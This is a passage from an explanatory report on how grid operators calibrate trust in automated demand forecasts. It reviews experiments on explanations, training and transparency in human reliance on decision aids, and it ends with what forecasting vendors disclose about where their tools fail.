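The state estimator repeatedly adjusts its estimate of the grid's state until further changes are negligible, at which point it has converged. If the measurements conflict badly or are too few, it may never converge, and the control-room software raises an alarm. ERCOT's estimator converged in more than 99.98% of runs in 2025, against a goal of 97%, so this alarm is far rarer than the statistical warning flags, which would be false four times in five.

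When an estimator converges, operators know that the measurements were sufficient to produce an answer, though that answer can still be wrong if the wrong data agree with one another. Operators can't tell whether the measurements were sufficient from a neural network's output, because the network performs the same fixed series of calculations on any numbers and always returns a result.

The simplest substitute would be to show, beside the forecast, how many inputs are live, held or estimated. But some inputs matter far more than others. In Stratigakos and Andrianesis's 15-minute forecasts, the plant's own latest reading mattered most, and the worst-case squared error was about 17 times as large without it as with it. A display showing "23 of 24 readings live" could therefore mean a harmless gap or a serious one.

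A closer equivalent to the convergence alarm would be to run the forecast several times with different plausible values for the missing data. For the cold Tuesday, the program could try 40,000, 43,000 and 46,000 MW for the missing 6 a.m. demand. If the resulting forecasts for the evening peak differed by 100 MW, the operator could ignore the gap. If they differed by 4,000 MW, the remaining data would be too weak to support a single forecast, and the program could raise an alarm. Engineers would have to choose the range carefully, because a range drawn only from mild days would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

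Neither display would have revealed ERCOT's double subtraction, because every input was live. Running the main and backup forecasts side by side might have revealed it, since the gap between them would have widened as the holiday approached. However, both were too low that week, so close agreement between them would not have meant the forecast was right.

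## Does explaining why a tool errs improve trust calibration?

ERCOT could attribute its December 2022 forecast errors to a doubled holiday adjustment, and PJM could attribute its own to a steep temperature drop on a holiday weekend, a combination absent from its model's training data. Explanations like these tend to make people more willing to use a tool again. But operators also need to know when to use it, and experiments suggest that an explanation can increase willingness without improving that judgement.

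### The camouflaged soldier

The most direct evidence comes from three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to help them decide whether each slide of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, showed a camouflaged soldier.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

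People may react so strongly to errors because they expect machines to be nearly perfect. Oduor (2006) argues in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* that people remember an error well when it contradicts this expectation, so they underestimate how often the aid is right. An explanation might help by making errors less surprising.

Whether restoring trust is desirable depends on the tool. If a planner gives up on a good demand forecast after one bad morning, an explanation that restores the planner's trust is useful. But if the forecast has been getting worse for two years because households are installing heat pumps, the same explanation could keep the planner relying on it for another winter.

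### More trust with the same judgement

In this example, an aid gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A person follows 60% of its correct advice and 60% of its incorrect advice. After an explanation, the person follows 80% of each. The last column of the table shows what better judgement would look like. The bottom row assumes that a person who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer.

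| | Before | General rise in trust | Better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| All advice followed | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Correct final answers | 56 | 68 | 78 |

The general rise in trust increases correct answers from 56 to 68, but only because the person follows the aid more often and the aid is usually right. The person is no better at telling right advice from wrong, yet a researcher who measured only reliance or accuracy might conclude that the explanation had taught the person about the aid's errors.

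The same increase in reliance does harm in conditions where the aid usually fails. If the aid is right in only 30 of 100 cases, raising reliance from 60% to 80% means that users follow wrong advice in 56 cases instead of 42, and correct final answers fall from 46 to 38. If a tool is outside its operating envelope on only a few days a year, greater reliance could therefore improve decisions over the year but worsen them on the days when the grid has the least spare capacity.

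Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates judgement from willingness. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person follows and *F* the share of wrong advice. The person's ability to tell them apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, *d′* is 0 before the explanation and still 0 after the general rise in trust, but with better judgement it is about 1.4.

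Subtracting *F* from *H* can make people seem less discerning when they have only become more willing to follow advice of any kind. If someone goes from following 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice to following 90% and 76%, the gap narrows from 20 points to 14, but *d′* is about 0.6 both times.

A person with good judgement may still not beat the tool. The person in the last column gets 78 answers right, but would get 80 by always following the tool. Rejecting yes-or-no advice improves the result only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong, and this person rejects 16 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

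In five experiments on face matching, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people a simulated facial recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. The system improved their performance, but they consistently did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs of faces that people usually find easy, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions. The same person can therefore over-rely and under-rely on a tool in the same task, and neither problem shows up in an average level of reliance.

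### Three things called an explanation

Researchers use "explanation" for at least three kinds of information. They are easiest to tell apart in the earlier example, where a region's ten winters of records never went below −5 °C and the forecast for a −12 °C evening was 500 MW too low.

- A general reason why the tool can err would be that the model learned from mild winters and may be wrong in colder weather.
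- An account of how the tool works would be that a program fitted a straight line to past temperatures and demand.
- A reason for one output would be that tonight's forecast is 5,200 MW because the line gives 4,000 MW at 0 °C and adds 100 MW for each of the twelve degrees below that.

A general explanation of why a tool errs is the same every day. A vague one, such as "demand is hard to predict", can raise or lower trust in the tool as a whole but can't help anyone pick out the days when the tool does badly. An explanation is more useful if it refers to something the planner can check, such as the temperature. The next section covers training of that kind.

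Explaining how the tool works leaves the planner with more to work out. A planner who knows that the model fits a straight line, and that many local heat pumps have electric backup heaters, could predict that the forecast will be too low in severe cold. But a new planner might not know either fact, and an experienced one might not have time to connect them during a busy shift.

An explanation of a single output changes from day to day, so it is more likely to help planners tell good forecasts from bad ones. But the explanation of the 5,200 MW forecast accurately describes the calculation and looks as sensible as the explanation of a correct forecast would. A planner would spot the error only if they already knew that the line doesn't hold at −12 °C.

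Dzindolet and colleagues tested the effect of giving people a general reason for a tool's errors. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) describes a related experiment on how a failure's cause affects how much people trust and use an aid. It reports "some support" for its theory of what shapes trust, but that finding is too vague to help a trainer choose between explanations.

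### Showing people how the aid works

Oduor tested whether people use an aid better when they can see its method. Ninety psychology students played a computer game in which they ran a simulated San Francisco and tried to improve its residents' health. An aid suggested actions, such as adding a hospital or changing a tax rate. Each suggestion had a 75% chance of being good for half the students and a 25% chance for the other half. Within each half, a third of the students saw the aid's method as text, a third saw it as a diagram with a short text, and a third didn't see it.

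The display showed which problem in the city had led to each suggestion, so it combined an explanation of how the aid works with a reason for the individual output. Arrows in the diagram linked city properties that affected one another, and colours marked which to raise or lower.

The aid made no errors during practice, then its performance dropped to the assigned level. Students rated the aid on a five-point scale after practice and again halfway through the game. Oduor concluded that showing the method directly affected trust, but it clearly affected only two of the five ratings. It had no clear effect on how reliable or competent the aid seemed, or on how much faith the students had in it.

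One of the two was how understandable the aid seemed. That rating fell by 0.49 points among students who couldn't see the method, 0.40 among those who saw the diagram and only 0.05 among those who saw the text. The other was personal attachment, meaning how much students liked using the aid and would miss it. That rating fell by 0.59 points without the method, 0.47 with the text and 0.13 with the diagram.

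Only the students who saw the diagram followed the better aid clearly more often than the worse one. In sessions that typically offered about 24 suggestions, they carried out an average of 8.8 from the better aid and 5.9 from the worse one. The students who read the text reported the smallest loss of understanding, but they showed no clear difference in how often they followed the two aids. People's sense that they understand a tool may therefore be a poor indicator of how well they use it.

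The diagram's advantage is uncertain. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a clear effect in one group with no clear effect in two others doesn't prove that the groups differ. The figures also count every suggestion that students followed, whether good or bad. About 18 of the better aid's 24 suggestions would have been good, so even if students followed only good suggestions, they left about half of the good ones unused.

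The game suggests what harm poor calibration can do. Oduor grouped students by how many suggestions they followed and how often they acted on their own, then compared the health of their cities.

| | Better aid | Worse aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly followed the aid | 54.7 | 38.4 |
| Mostly acted on their own | 44.9 | 62.5 |

Following the worse aid was associated with a loss of 24 points, and ignoring the better one with a loss of about 10. In this game, an explanation that raised trust in both aids equally would probably have done more harm than good. But the students chose how much to follow the aid, and the more skilful players may have preferred to act alone. If so, these figures overstate the loss from following the worse aid and understate the loss from ignoring the better one.

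Some students still wanted an explanation after seeing the method. When Oduor asked those who had seen it how to improve it, a fifth of the answers were requests for better explanations of the suggestions.

### Showing people the data behind a forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the work of a control room. Participants decided whether to close a school, which was supposed to close if more than six inches of snow fell. An automated forecast was right 70% or 90% of the time, and some participants also saw the raw data behind it.

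Short ran the task twice, with a different cause of error each time. In one run, with 208 participants, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the raw data agreed with it even when both were wrong. In the other, with another 163 participants, the errors came from a miscalculation, so checking the raw data could reveal the mismatch.

On a grid, raw data would help in much the same way. If the weather feed gives −12 °C and the demand forecast is typical of a mild evening, a planner who sees both can tell that something is wrong. But if the weather forecast is too warm, the demand forecast will match it and the planner will see nothing unusual.

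Participants reported high trust in the forecasts with or without the raw data. When forecasts were more reliable, participants trusted them more, relied on them more and made more accurate decisions, but they still relied on highly reliable forecasts less than they should have. Short found only trends suggesting that raw data help most when the forecast is less reliable. The two causes of error were tested in separate experiments, so a difference between the results could also come from differences between the participants.

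Snow forecasts also show why a researcher has to define "wrong advice" carefully. As Short points out, a forecast of three inches when five fall does no harm, because the school should stay open either way. But a forecast of four inches when seven fall leads to the wrong decision. Similarly, a demand forecast that is 1,000 MW too low may change nothing on a day with plenty of spare generation, but on a day with little, it may lead planners not to start a plant they need.

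Many other experiments have tested transparency, meaning any information that helps people understand what an automated system is doing and why. This can be an account of how the system works, its confidence in an answer or the raw data. Short summarises a meta-analysis of such experiments by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which separated routine operation from cases where the automation fails. The table gives the average effects on a standardised scale, on which 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

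| Effect of transparency on | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Reliance | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency increased reliance about four times as much when the automation failed as it did in routine operation, but reduced errors less than half as much. This is roughly what we would expect if transparency partly raised trust in general. But people still made fewer errors with transparency during failures, so they must also have learned something useful from it. The comparison is rough because different experiments may have contributed to each figure.

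Experiments disagree about whether transparency helps people match their trust to a tool's reliability. Short reports that Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) found in a simulated coffee factory that more information made trust depend more strongly on the system's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a task directing uncrewed vehicles, where trust in the less reliable system fell less when participants had more information. The extra information still made participants' decisions more accurate, and they rejected less of the weaker system's good advice.

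Higher trust in a weak system may be justified in such a case. A tool that is right 65% of the time is more useful when people can see enough of its workings to catch its errors. Trust questionnaires can't distinguish this justified trust from blind faith, which is another reason to count right and wrong advice separately.

### A warning instead of an explanation

If explanations can raise trust too much, a trainer might prefer to tell operators to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this on 131 people. Some sorted geometric figures according to unknown rules, and others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or fake. They did the task first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it much less accurate for part of the experiment.

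Peters and Scharlau gave one group neutral instructions and told the other to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. They expected the sceptical group to do better, but it did worse.

One possible reason, based on the earlier arithmetic, is that a warning that doesn't specify when the advice will be wrong doesn't help people choose which advice to reject. If an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and such a warning lowers reliance on it from 80% to 60%, people avoid 4 wrong answers but lose 16 right ones. The warning may also have distracted people from the pictures.

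Participants' self-reported trust was even less informative. They reported more trust and less distrust after the advice got worse, whichever instructions they had received. Peters and Scharlau had expected the opposite. A control room that surveyed its staff after a run of bad forecasts could therefore find that trust in the tool had risen.

The experiment's design is useful apart from its results, because Peters and Scharlau knew what each person had answered without advice. If a tool recommends scheduling an extra plant and the planner would have done so anyway, the decision matches the advice but shows no reliance on it. A change of mind is better evidence, and they counted how often people switched from their own answer to the advice. They also used signal detection theory to separate over-reliance from under-reliance. The same method could test the effect of explaining why a tool errs.

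Peters and Scharlau also argue that trust and distrust can exist together. A planner who uses the demand forecast but calls the weather desk about the temperature shows both, and on a cold day that is probably the right response. A single scale from distrust to trust would place that planner in the middle, next to a colleague who has no opinion. Peters and Scharlau cite a review that found only 14% of studies on appropriate trust in AI considered distrust.

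### From students to shift operators

Students in these experiments see failures at a rate that no control room would tolerate. In Oduor's game, even the better aid would make about six bad suggestions in a ten-minute session. If a demand forecast fails on ten days a year and five teams share the shifts equally, each team sees about two failures a year. An operator would then need three years to see as many failures as a student sees in ten minutes. Researchers have a practical reason for using such poor aids, since observing 20 errors by a tool that is right 99% of the time would take about 2,000 cases per person.

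When a tool rarely fails, an explanation may have to correct too much trust instead of too little. In the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, students became too suspicious after seeing errors, so restoring trust often helped. An operator who has watched a forecast perform well for two years may trust it too much in unusual weather, and an explanation that raises trust further would then worsen calibration.

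Oduor's students also got more immediate feedback than operators do, because the screen showed a running count of the aid's errors. Operators learn the next day whether a demand forecast was right, but they may never learn whether they were right to reject a switching recommendation. If the line stays within its limit after they choose another action, the recommended one might have worked just as well.

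Professionals may also start from a different level of trust. Oduor describes an experiment by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did, while the students had more confidence in their own ability. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) concluded in *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway automation, that trust in a real safety-critical system may differ from trust in a laboratory one. Students have little to lose. Oduor offered them a chance to win a $100 prize, and Peters and Scharlau paid a €40 bonus to the three best performers in the laboratory, whereas an operator who wrongly rejects a forecast may have to explain a blackout.

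Some of these differences could make explanations more useful to operators than to students. A student sorting figures by an unknown rule has nothing to check an explanation against. An experienced operator knows which towns heat with electricity and how demand changed in the last cold spell, so an equally short explanation could help them predict much better when the tool will fail.

Even a good explanation may do little to change how much operators rely on a tool during a storm, when their workload is high. Short cites a 2025 experiment by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted reliance less well when people were busier.

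Control-room operators also have to remember an explanation for longer. Oduor's students saw the aid's method on the screen beside each suggestion, but an operator might hear in an autumn training course why a forecast fails in severe cold and not need to remember it until two winters later.

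## Does teaching people when a tool errs change what they do?

A course could teach only when a tool errs, not why, for example that a forecast tends to be too low when it is colder than −5 °C. In experiments, lessons like this change how people rate a tool and sometimes how they use it. The effect on their results is smaller and less certain.

### Trust in a situation

Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues (1997) argued in *Trust in decision aids* that people should decide how much to trust a tool in each situation, rather than overall. Lee and See call a similar idea specificity.

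Experienced people can trust separate machines to different degrees. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which one drone in a group was unreliable. The pilots kept trusting the other drones, although the unreliable one added to their mental workload. This is harder to do with forecasts, because good and bad ones appear on the same screen under the same name.

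Telling people a tool's overall accuracy doesn't give them this kind of trust, and it can backfire. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe a laboratory study in which some people agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and a person follows it in a random 80% of them and gives the opposite answer in the rest. The person is right in

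$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of cases, against 80% for someone who always follows the aid. To do better than 80%, the person has to know which cases to reject.

Stating a model's accuracy may also affect people's trust only briefly. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an experiment in which a stated accuracy affected trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once people had watched the model work. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which studied tutorials built from a machine-learning model, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

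### Controllers and free flight

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003), air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation used an automated tool to help them look for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training on the tool's lower reliability in free flight.

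The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight than the others did, as Masalonis had predicted. Their overall performance was no better. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones, which Masalonis calls a shift in bias.

Signal detection theory explains why this doesn't count as better judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller goes from catching 80% of real conflicts and raising false alarms on 10% of harmless pairs to catching 88% and raising false alarms on 17%. The controller's *d′*, which measures how well someone tells the two apart, is about 2.1 both times. The shift may still be worthwhile where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with aircraft. A planner who became readier to start an extra plant in severe cold would likewise be accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

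More strangely, the trained controllers were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, according to their answers on a new questionnaire. This was mostly appropriate, since the tool was usually right. Perhaps knowing where the tool was weak made them more comfortable with it elsewhere. But a general score can't show whether they also questioned it more in free flight, which was the point of the lesson.

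Controllers' trust in the tool was related to how readily they accepted its judgements only in the untrained group. The trained controllers may have relied on what they had learned instead of how they felt about the tool.

### A rule for rerouting aircraft

Masalonis later ran a similar experiment with Woroch and another colleague for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They recruited 16 volunteers at the agency's technical centre, none of whom had experience of traffic flow management, the job of steering air traffic around storms and congestion.

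In each of ten scenarios, participants had four minutes to reroute five flights after a storm blocked their planned route. They aimed to pick the one of six open routes with the highest score, which combined weather, congestion and delay. Looking up a route took three seconds, so checking all six for every flight would have taken 90 seconds. Participants also had to report crowded airspace and sort incoming messages. Each of these side tasks needed four responses in quiet scenarios and ten in busy ones.

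In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. When it was reliable and gave one recommendation, it recommended the best route for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, it recommended the second- or third-best. The tool was reliable when it used algorithm X for eastbound flights or algorithm Y for westbound ones.

All 16 participants learned that the tool's reliability would vary from scenario to scenario. Half also saw three slides that gave the rule and a reason for it, which was that the developers of each algorithm had consulted the airline and controllers who handled flights in that direction. They kept the rule on a reference card, and the screen showed the direction and the algorithm before each scenario began. The experiment therefore compares a specific rule with a general warning, which is more informative than comparing it with no warning.

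The two groups scored almost the same in the two scenarios without the tool, so neither was better at the task itself. With the tool, the trained group's average score was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The groups did equally well in quiet scenarios, but the trained group scored higher in busy ones (p = 0.010). The gain was probably a few per cent, since the average scores all lay between about 3,950 and 4,300 points.

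The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed much more.

| Average rating | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's performance in reliable scenarios | 7.19 | 5.46 |
| Tool's performance in unreliable scenarios | 4.03 | 4.75 |
| Tool's performance, at the end | 7.13 | 5.00 |
| Trust in the tool, at the end | 6.25 | 4.88 |
| Likelihood of using a suggested route | 6.56 | 4.81 |

The difference in trust could be due to chance (p = 0.092). In the first two rows, the trained group's ratings separated the two kinds of scenario by about three points, and the untrained group's by less than one. This looks like good calibration in the trained group, but participants rated each scenario before they saw its scores, so the trained group may partly have been repeating what they had learned from the slides.

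Trained participants also reported relying on the tool more when it was reliable than when it wasn't, while the others reported relying on it about equally in both cases. These were again self-reports, not counts of how often participants followed good and bad advice.

It isn't clear that the lesson helped anyone reject a bad recommendation. If that were its main benefit, the trained group's advantage should have been larger in the unreliable scenarios, but Woroch and colleagues found no significant evidence in the scores that it was. They suggest that trained participants saved time because they knew when they could accept a route without checking every alternative. That would explain why the rule helped only when people were busy. However, each group had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on how often they rejected bad recommendations.

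The small groups also make the positive results less reliable. Each analysis tested 15 effects and combinations of effects, so some would look significant by chance. For example, the trained group rated the task's physical demand at 2.8 and the untrained group at 5.6, although both were clicking and typing through the same scenarios. The combined effect of training and workload on scores is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.003).

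In both aviation experiments, people taught about the tool's failures said they were more willing to accept its advice overall. This may reassure managers who worry that such training will put people off using a tool.

### Learning from selected examples

To write a rule, someone must already know where the tool fails. The direction of flight made a simple rule because the experimenters had built it into the tool, but a machine-learning model's errors seldom follow such a simple pattern. Mozannar and colleagues instead tried to teach the pattern of errors through examples, in an introductory session they call onboarding.

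The participants were crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks online) who answered questions about text passages with advice from an AI model. In the teaching phase, each worker answered a selected question with the model's help, then saw how well they and the model had done. The worker then saw what similar questions had in common and wrote down a lesson about whether to trust the model on such questions.

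To select the examples, Mozannar and colleagues needed a theory of what people take away from one. They assume that someone facing a new case recalls similar cases and lets them vote, with closer ones counting for more. Let *r* be 1 for a remembered case where relying on the tool was right and 0 where it was wrong, and let *K* be the similarity of that case to the new one, *z*. The person relies on the tool if

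$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\,K(z, z_i)}{\sum_i K(z, z_i)} > \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a planner remembers a −12 °C evening when the demand forecast failed and a −4 °C evening when it was fine. Tonight will be −9 °C, which feels 0.9 similar to the first evening and 0.6 similar to the second. The second evening's share of the total similarity is 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 0.4, so the planner doesn't rely on the forecast.

Each remembered case also has a radius within which the person considers it relevant. If the planner applies the −12 °C lesson to every evening below 5 °C, they will reject many good forecasts. If they apply it only to evenings almost identical to that one, they will hardly ever use it. The teaching method therefore uses contrasting cases near the edge of each region, one where the person should rely on the tool and one where they shouldn't. On the grid, these might be a −4 °C evening and a −6 °C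 evening.

A program chooses the examples one at a time. For each candidate, it calculates how many errors the person and the tool would make together if the person learned that example with a given radius, then keeps the one that reduces errors most. An engineer can also require that most cases within a region call for the same decision, so that the lesson makes sense to the learner.

About half of the workers who were taught correctly identified where the model tended to err, and their performance improved. The other half missed the pattern, even though the researchers had designed the lesson to reveal it and tested them straight afterwards. The improvement in the first group is also weaker evidence for the teaching than it seems, because workers who spot a pattern may be more attentive or more skilled, and part of their advantage could have existed before the lesson.

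Mozannar and colleagues define the right decision as rejecting the tool's answer only where the person's own answer is likely to be better. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the same thing. This matters for grid operators because people do not always do well in the conditions where a tool fails. Before Christmas Eve 2022, for example, PJM's forecast was too low, and its staff's corrections lowered it further. Woroch and colleagues mention an air traffic study in which people did better with a deliberately unreliable aid than with no aid. The unreliable aid resolved 80% of conflicts without creating new ones.

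A trainer choosing examples this way for a control room would need to know how accurate operators are without the tool in each condition. Few planners write down their own demand estimate before they look at the forecast, so someone would have to collect those estimates first.

### A document or a practice round

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about an AI system with trying it out. Sixty university students and staff, most of them experienced video game players, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by a computer. The pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map and the weapons that some targets carried. Getting close enough to identify a weapon could damage an aircraft, and the computer's aircraft was tougher than the human's.

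One group of 20 read a six-page document on how the computer pilot chose its path and what it did well and badly. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, with nothing at stake. The last 20 learned only how to give it commands. Each person then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz about what the pilot would do in a given situation. The pilot followed fixed rules and was not trained on data.

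| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz score (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Would it take a detour for nearby targets? | 80% right | 89% right | 75% right |
| Would it choose a near target or a distant cluster? | 60% right | 47% right | 45% right |
| Would it switch area for a lead of six targets? | 45% right | 47% right | 30% right |

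Neither average scores nor quiz totals differed significantly between the groups, but the groups used the computer pilot differently, especially in the first two rounds. Both taught groups more often gave it the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage. The untaught group began to do the same in later rounds, so the teaching mainly helped people find this division of labour sooner.

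Many readers learned one true thing about the system from the document and applied it too rigidly. They handed all the risk to the computer and protected their own aircraft, which reliably earned about 1,300 points. But they rarely reached the highest scores, because those required finishing early, which the computer couldn't do alone. A planner could make the same mistake by adding a fixed margin to every forecast below −5 °C.

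People who had the practice round were more willing to let the computer set its own priorities, because they had already seen what happened when it did. Six people in the other two groups said they avoided this mode because they didn't understand it and wouldn't risk trying it in a round that counted. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration than the others.

The quiz results hint at what each format is good for, although the groups were small. The practice group did best on the question about the computer taking detours, which anyone can see by watching it fly for a few minutes. The readers did best on the question about how it weighs a cluster of targets against a single one, which is harder to work out from watching. Failures of a demand forecast are also hard to learn by watching, since an operator could watch the forecast for months without seeing one. Practice can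 teach a rare failure only if the trainer puts it into the exercise.

The last question in the table was about an exact threshold. The computer moved to the busiest quarter of the map only if that quarter held at least seven more targets than the next busiest. More than half of the people who had read about the computer's decision rules still answered wrongly, and most participants said its formulas were too complex to use during play. By contrast, the FAA's rule had only two parts, and participants could look at the card.

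Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration. This is sensible, but they didn't test the combination.

The FAA's second experiment suggests that the difference between active and passive lessons can be small. *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019) compared eight new volunteers, who received the rerouting lesson as slides with extra screenshots, with eight people from the first experiment, who had tried each step in the software as they learned it. The hands-on learners did better in the first practice scenario, but the researchers found no evidence that they did better in the main task.

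Both groups had practice scenarios and detailed feedback before the main task, so the result doesn't show that reading alone is enough. It suggests that how people first met the material matters less once they practise. Woroch and Zingale point out that a bad first experience could still put people off a new tool. They recommend letting learners set their own pace and giving them specific feedback, both of which the slide version also did.

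### Recognising the condition

A lesson about a failure condition is useful only if people notice when the condition arises. Participants in the FAA's first experiment didn't have to notice it, because the screen showed them the direction and the algorithm each time. The experiment tested whether people can apply a rule, which is easier than remembering it and recognizing when it applies.

An example with invented numbers shows how much people could gain by deciding for themselves when a tool is likely to err. The tool is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 30% of cases in its failure condition, which make up a tenth of the total. A person working alone is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case. Someone who always follows the tool gets 84% right. Someone who recognises the failure condition every time, decides alone in those cases and follows the tool in the rest gets 88% right.

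If the person recognises the failure condition only half the time, the figure is 86%. Half of Mozannar and colleagues' workers recognised the pattern. If the person also mistakes 11% of ordinary cases for the failure condition, the gain disappears, because ordinary cases are much more common.

People don't always act on a visible cue. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed incorrect machine-learning recommendations even when the information they saw indicated very low confidence, they had the expertise to understand it, and they could usually do the task correctly without help. They still rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones, so the information or their own judgement had some effect. The study advises giving people a small amount of relevant information, because more can lead them to follow bad advice.

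Operators can see some of the conditions in which a tool fails, such as severe cold or a line out for maintenance. But a frozen sensor may give no visible cue, so teaching operators about it will do little good unless the display is also changed.

### How long a lesson lasts and how far it reaches

The FAA's experiments took about two and a half hours per person, including the training. Bowers and colleagues gave their quiz after four rounds of four minutes each. These results don't show what people would remember after a week, let alone after two winters.

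In one way, these experiments may understate the value of teaching. The untaught players in Bowers and colleagues' game caught up within a few rounds because they could see at once what worked. The FAA's participants saw the score of every route after each scenario, and only the complexity of the rule kept the untrained group from working it out. Operators see too few failures to catch up this way, so if a course doesn't teach them where a tool fails, they may find out only in an emergency.

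People may need practice before they can use a lesson, even one they remember. Eight of the 20 people who read the document about the computer pilot said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. An operator who has read about a failure condition but never rehearsed it would have the same difficulty on the first night of a storm.

It is harder to judge whether teaching helps in conditions that the lessons didn't cover. The FAA's rule covered every combination of algorithm and direction, so there was no new condition to test. Mozannar and colleagues tested workers on a random selection of questions. Their theory of learning implies that lessons apply only to similar cases, because a person who meets a case outside the radius of every example they remember falls back on their prior beliefs. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive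 Explanations* (2021) argues that the usual experimental setup is too narrow because AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, so it tests people on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

People might be better able to apply a lesson to new cases if it includes a reason they can check as well as a rule. A planner who knows only that the forecast runs too low at temperatures below −5 °C has no guidance for a windy evening at −3 °C. One who also knows that heat pumps switch on backup heaters when they can't keep up might see that wind, which draws heat out of houses, could cause the same error at a milder temperature. Participants in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* found their tutorial useful but couldn't understand why the model treated some words as signs of deception, so they had little basis for judging words the tutorial hadn't covered.

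Experience with other systems can also mislead people. Among the two groups that Bowers and colleagues taught, participants with experience of AI or machine learning scored 1.45 on the quiz, while those without it scored 2.11. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the experienced participants assumed the computer pilot would behave like other systems they knew. Participants without that experience often wrongly assumed that any such system keeps learning as it runs. An operator who believed this of a demand forecast might expect it to correct itself after the first cold night, but its errors would continue until an engineer retrained it.

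## What do vendors disclose about where their tools fail?

When a utility buys a forecast, the supplier is usually best placed to find out when the model fails, because it knows what data the model was trained on and may have seen the same model fail for other customers. Most suppliers publish very little about their training data or these failures.

### What the public documents contain

The table below covers five suppliers. GE's entry comes from a 2020 brochure for a control-room forecasting module, Hitachi Energy's from the product page *Nostradamus AI Energy Forecasting Software Solution*, and Itron's from its post on the December 2022 storm. Enverus, which sells energy data and forecasts, described two recent cold spells in a series of posts called *Precision Power Forecasting*.

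Open Climate Fix is a non-profit company that built a solar forecast for Great Britain's system operator. Its entries come from two reports, *Progress Report* (2022) and *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2022), and from the model card for *PVNet2*. A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and tests.

A dash means that the document has nothing on the point.

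| Document | Date | Training period | Error by condition | Known failure conditions | Missing data | Warning of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE brochure | 2020 | — | — | — | Cleans data; alarm for missing input | — |
| Open Climate Fix reports | June 2022 | 2020 | — | Forecasts made at night; some weather patterns | Slower satellite images; two sources of solar data | Estimates uncertainty but doesn't display it |
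| Itron post | Undated, on December 2022 | Typically 3–5 years | — | Sudden temperature drops; record cold; weekend holidays | — | — |
| Open Climate Fix model card | Updated August 2025 | 2019–2022 | — | — | — | — |
| Enverus posts | Undated, on December 2025 and January 2026 | — | Average for one cold week | — | — | — |
| Hitachi Energy product page | Undated | — | — | — | Named as a problem, with no method given | — |

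Vendors may disclose more in contracts and customer manuals than they do publicly. Hitachi Energy, for example, says its software gives users information about a model's performance in training and testing.

GE's alarms come closest to warning of unfamiliar inputs. They can flag missing data, a steep change, or a forecast that differs sharply from the previous one. But a model given inputs far outside its training data can produce a smooth, stable forecast that triggers none of these alarms.

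### Failures that suppliers describe

Itron's post is the most useful of the commercial documents. It explains that short-term models often use yesterday's temperature as well as today's. This usually improves the forecast, but after a sudden drop in temperature, yesterday's warmer weather still influences it. Itron calls this the "late-to-the-party" problem.

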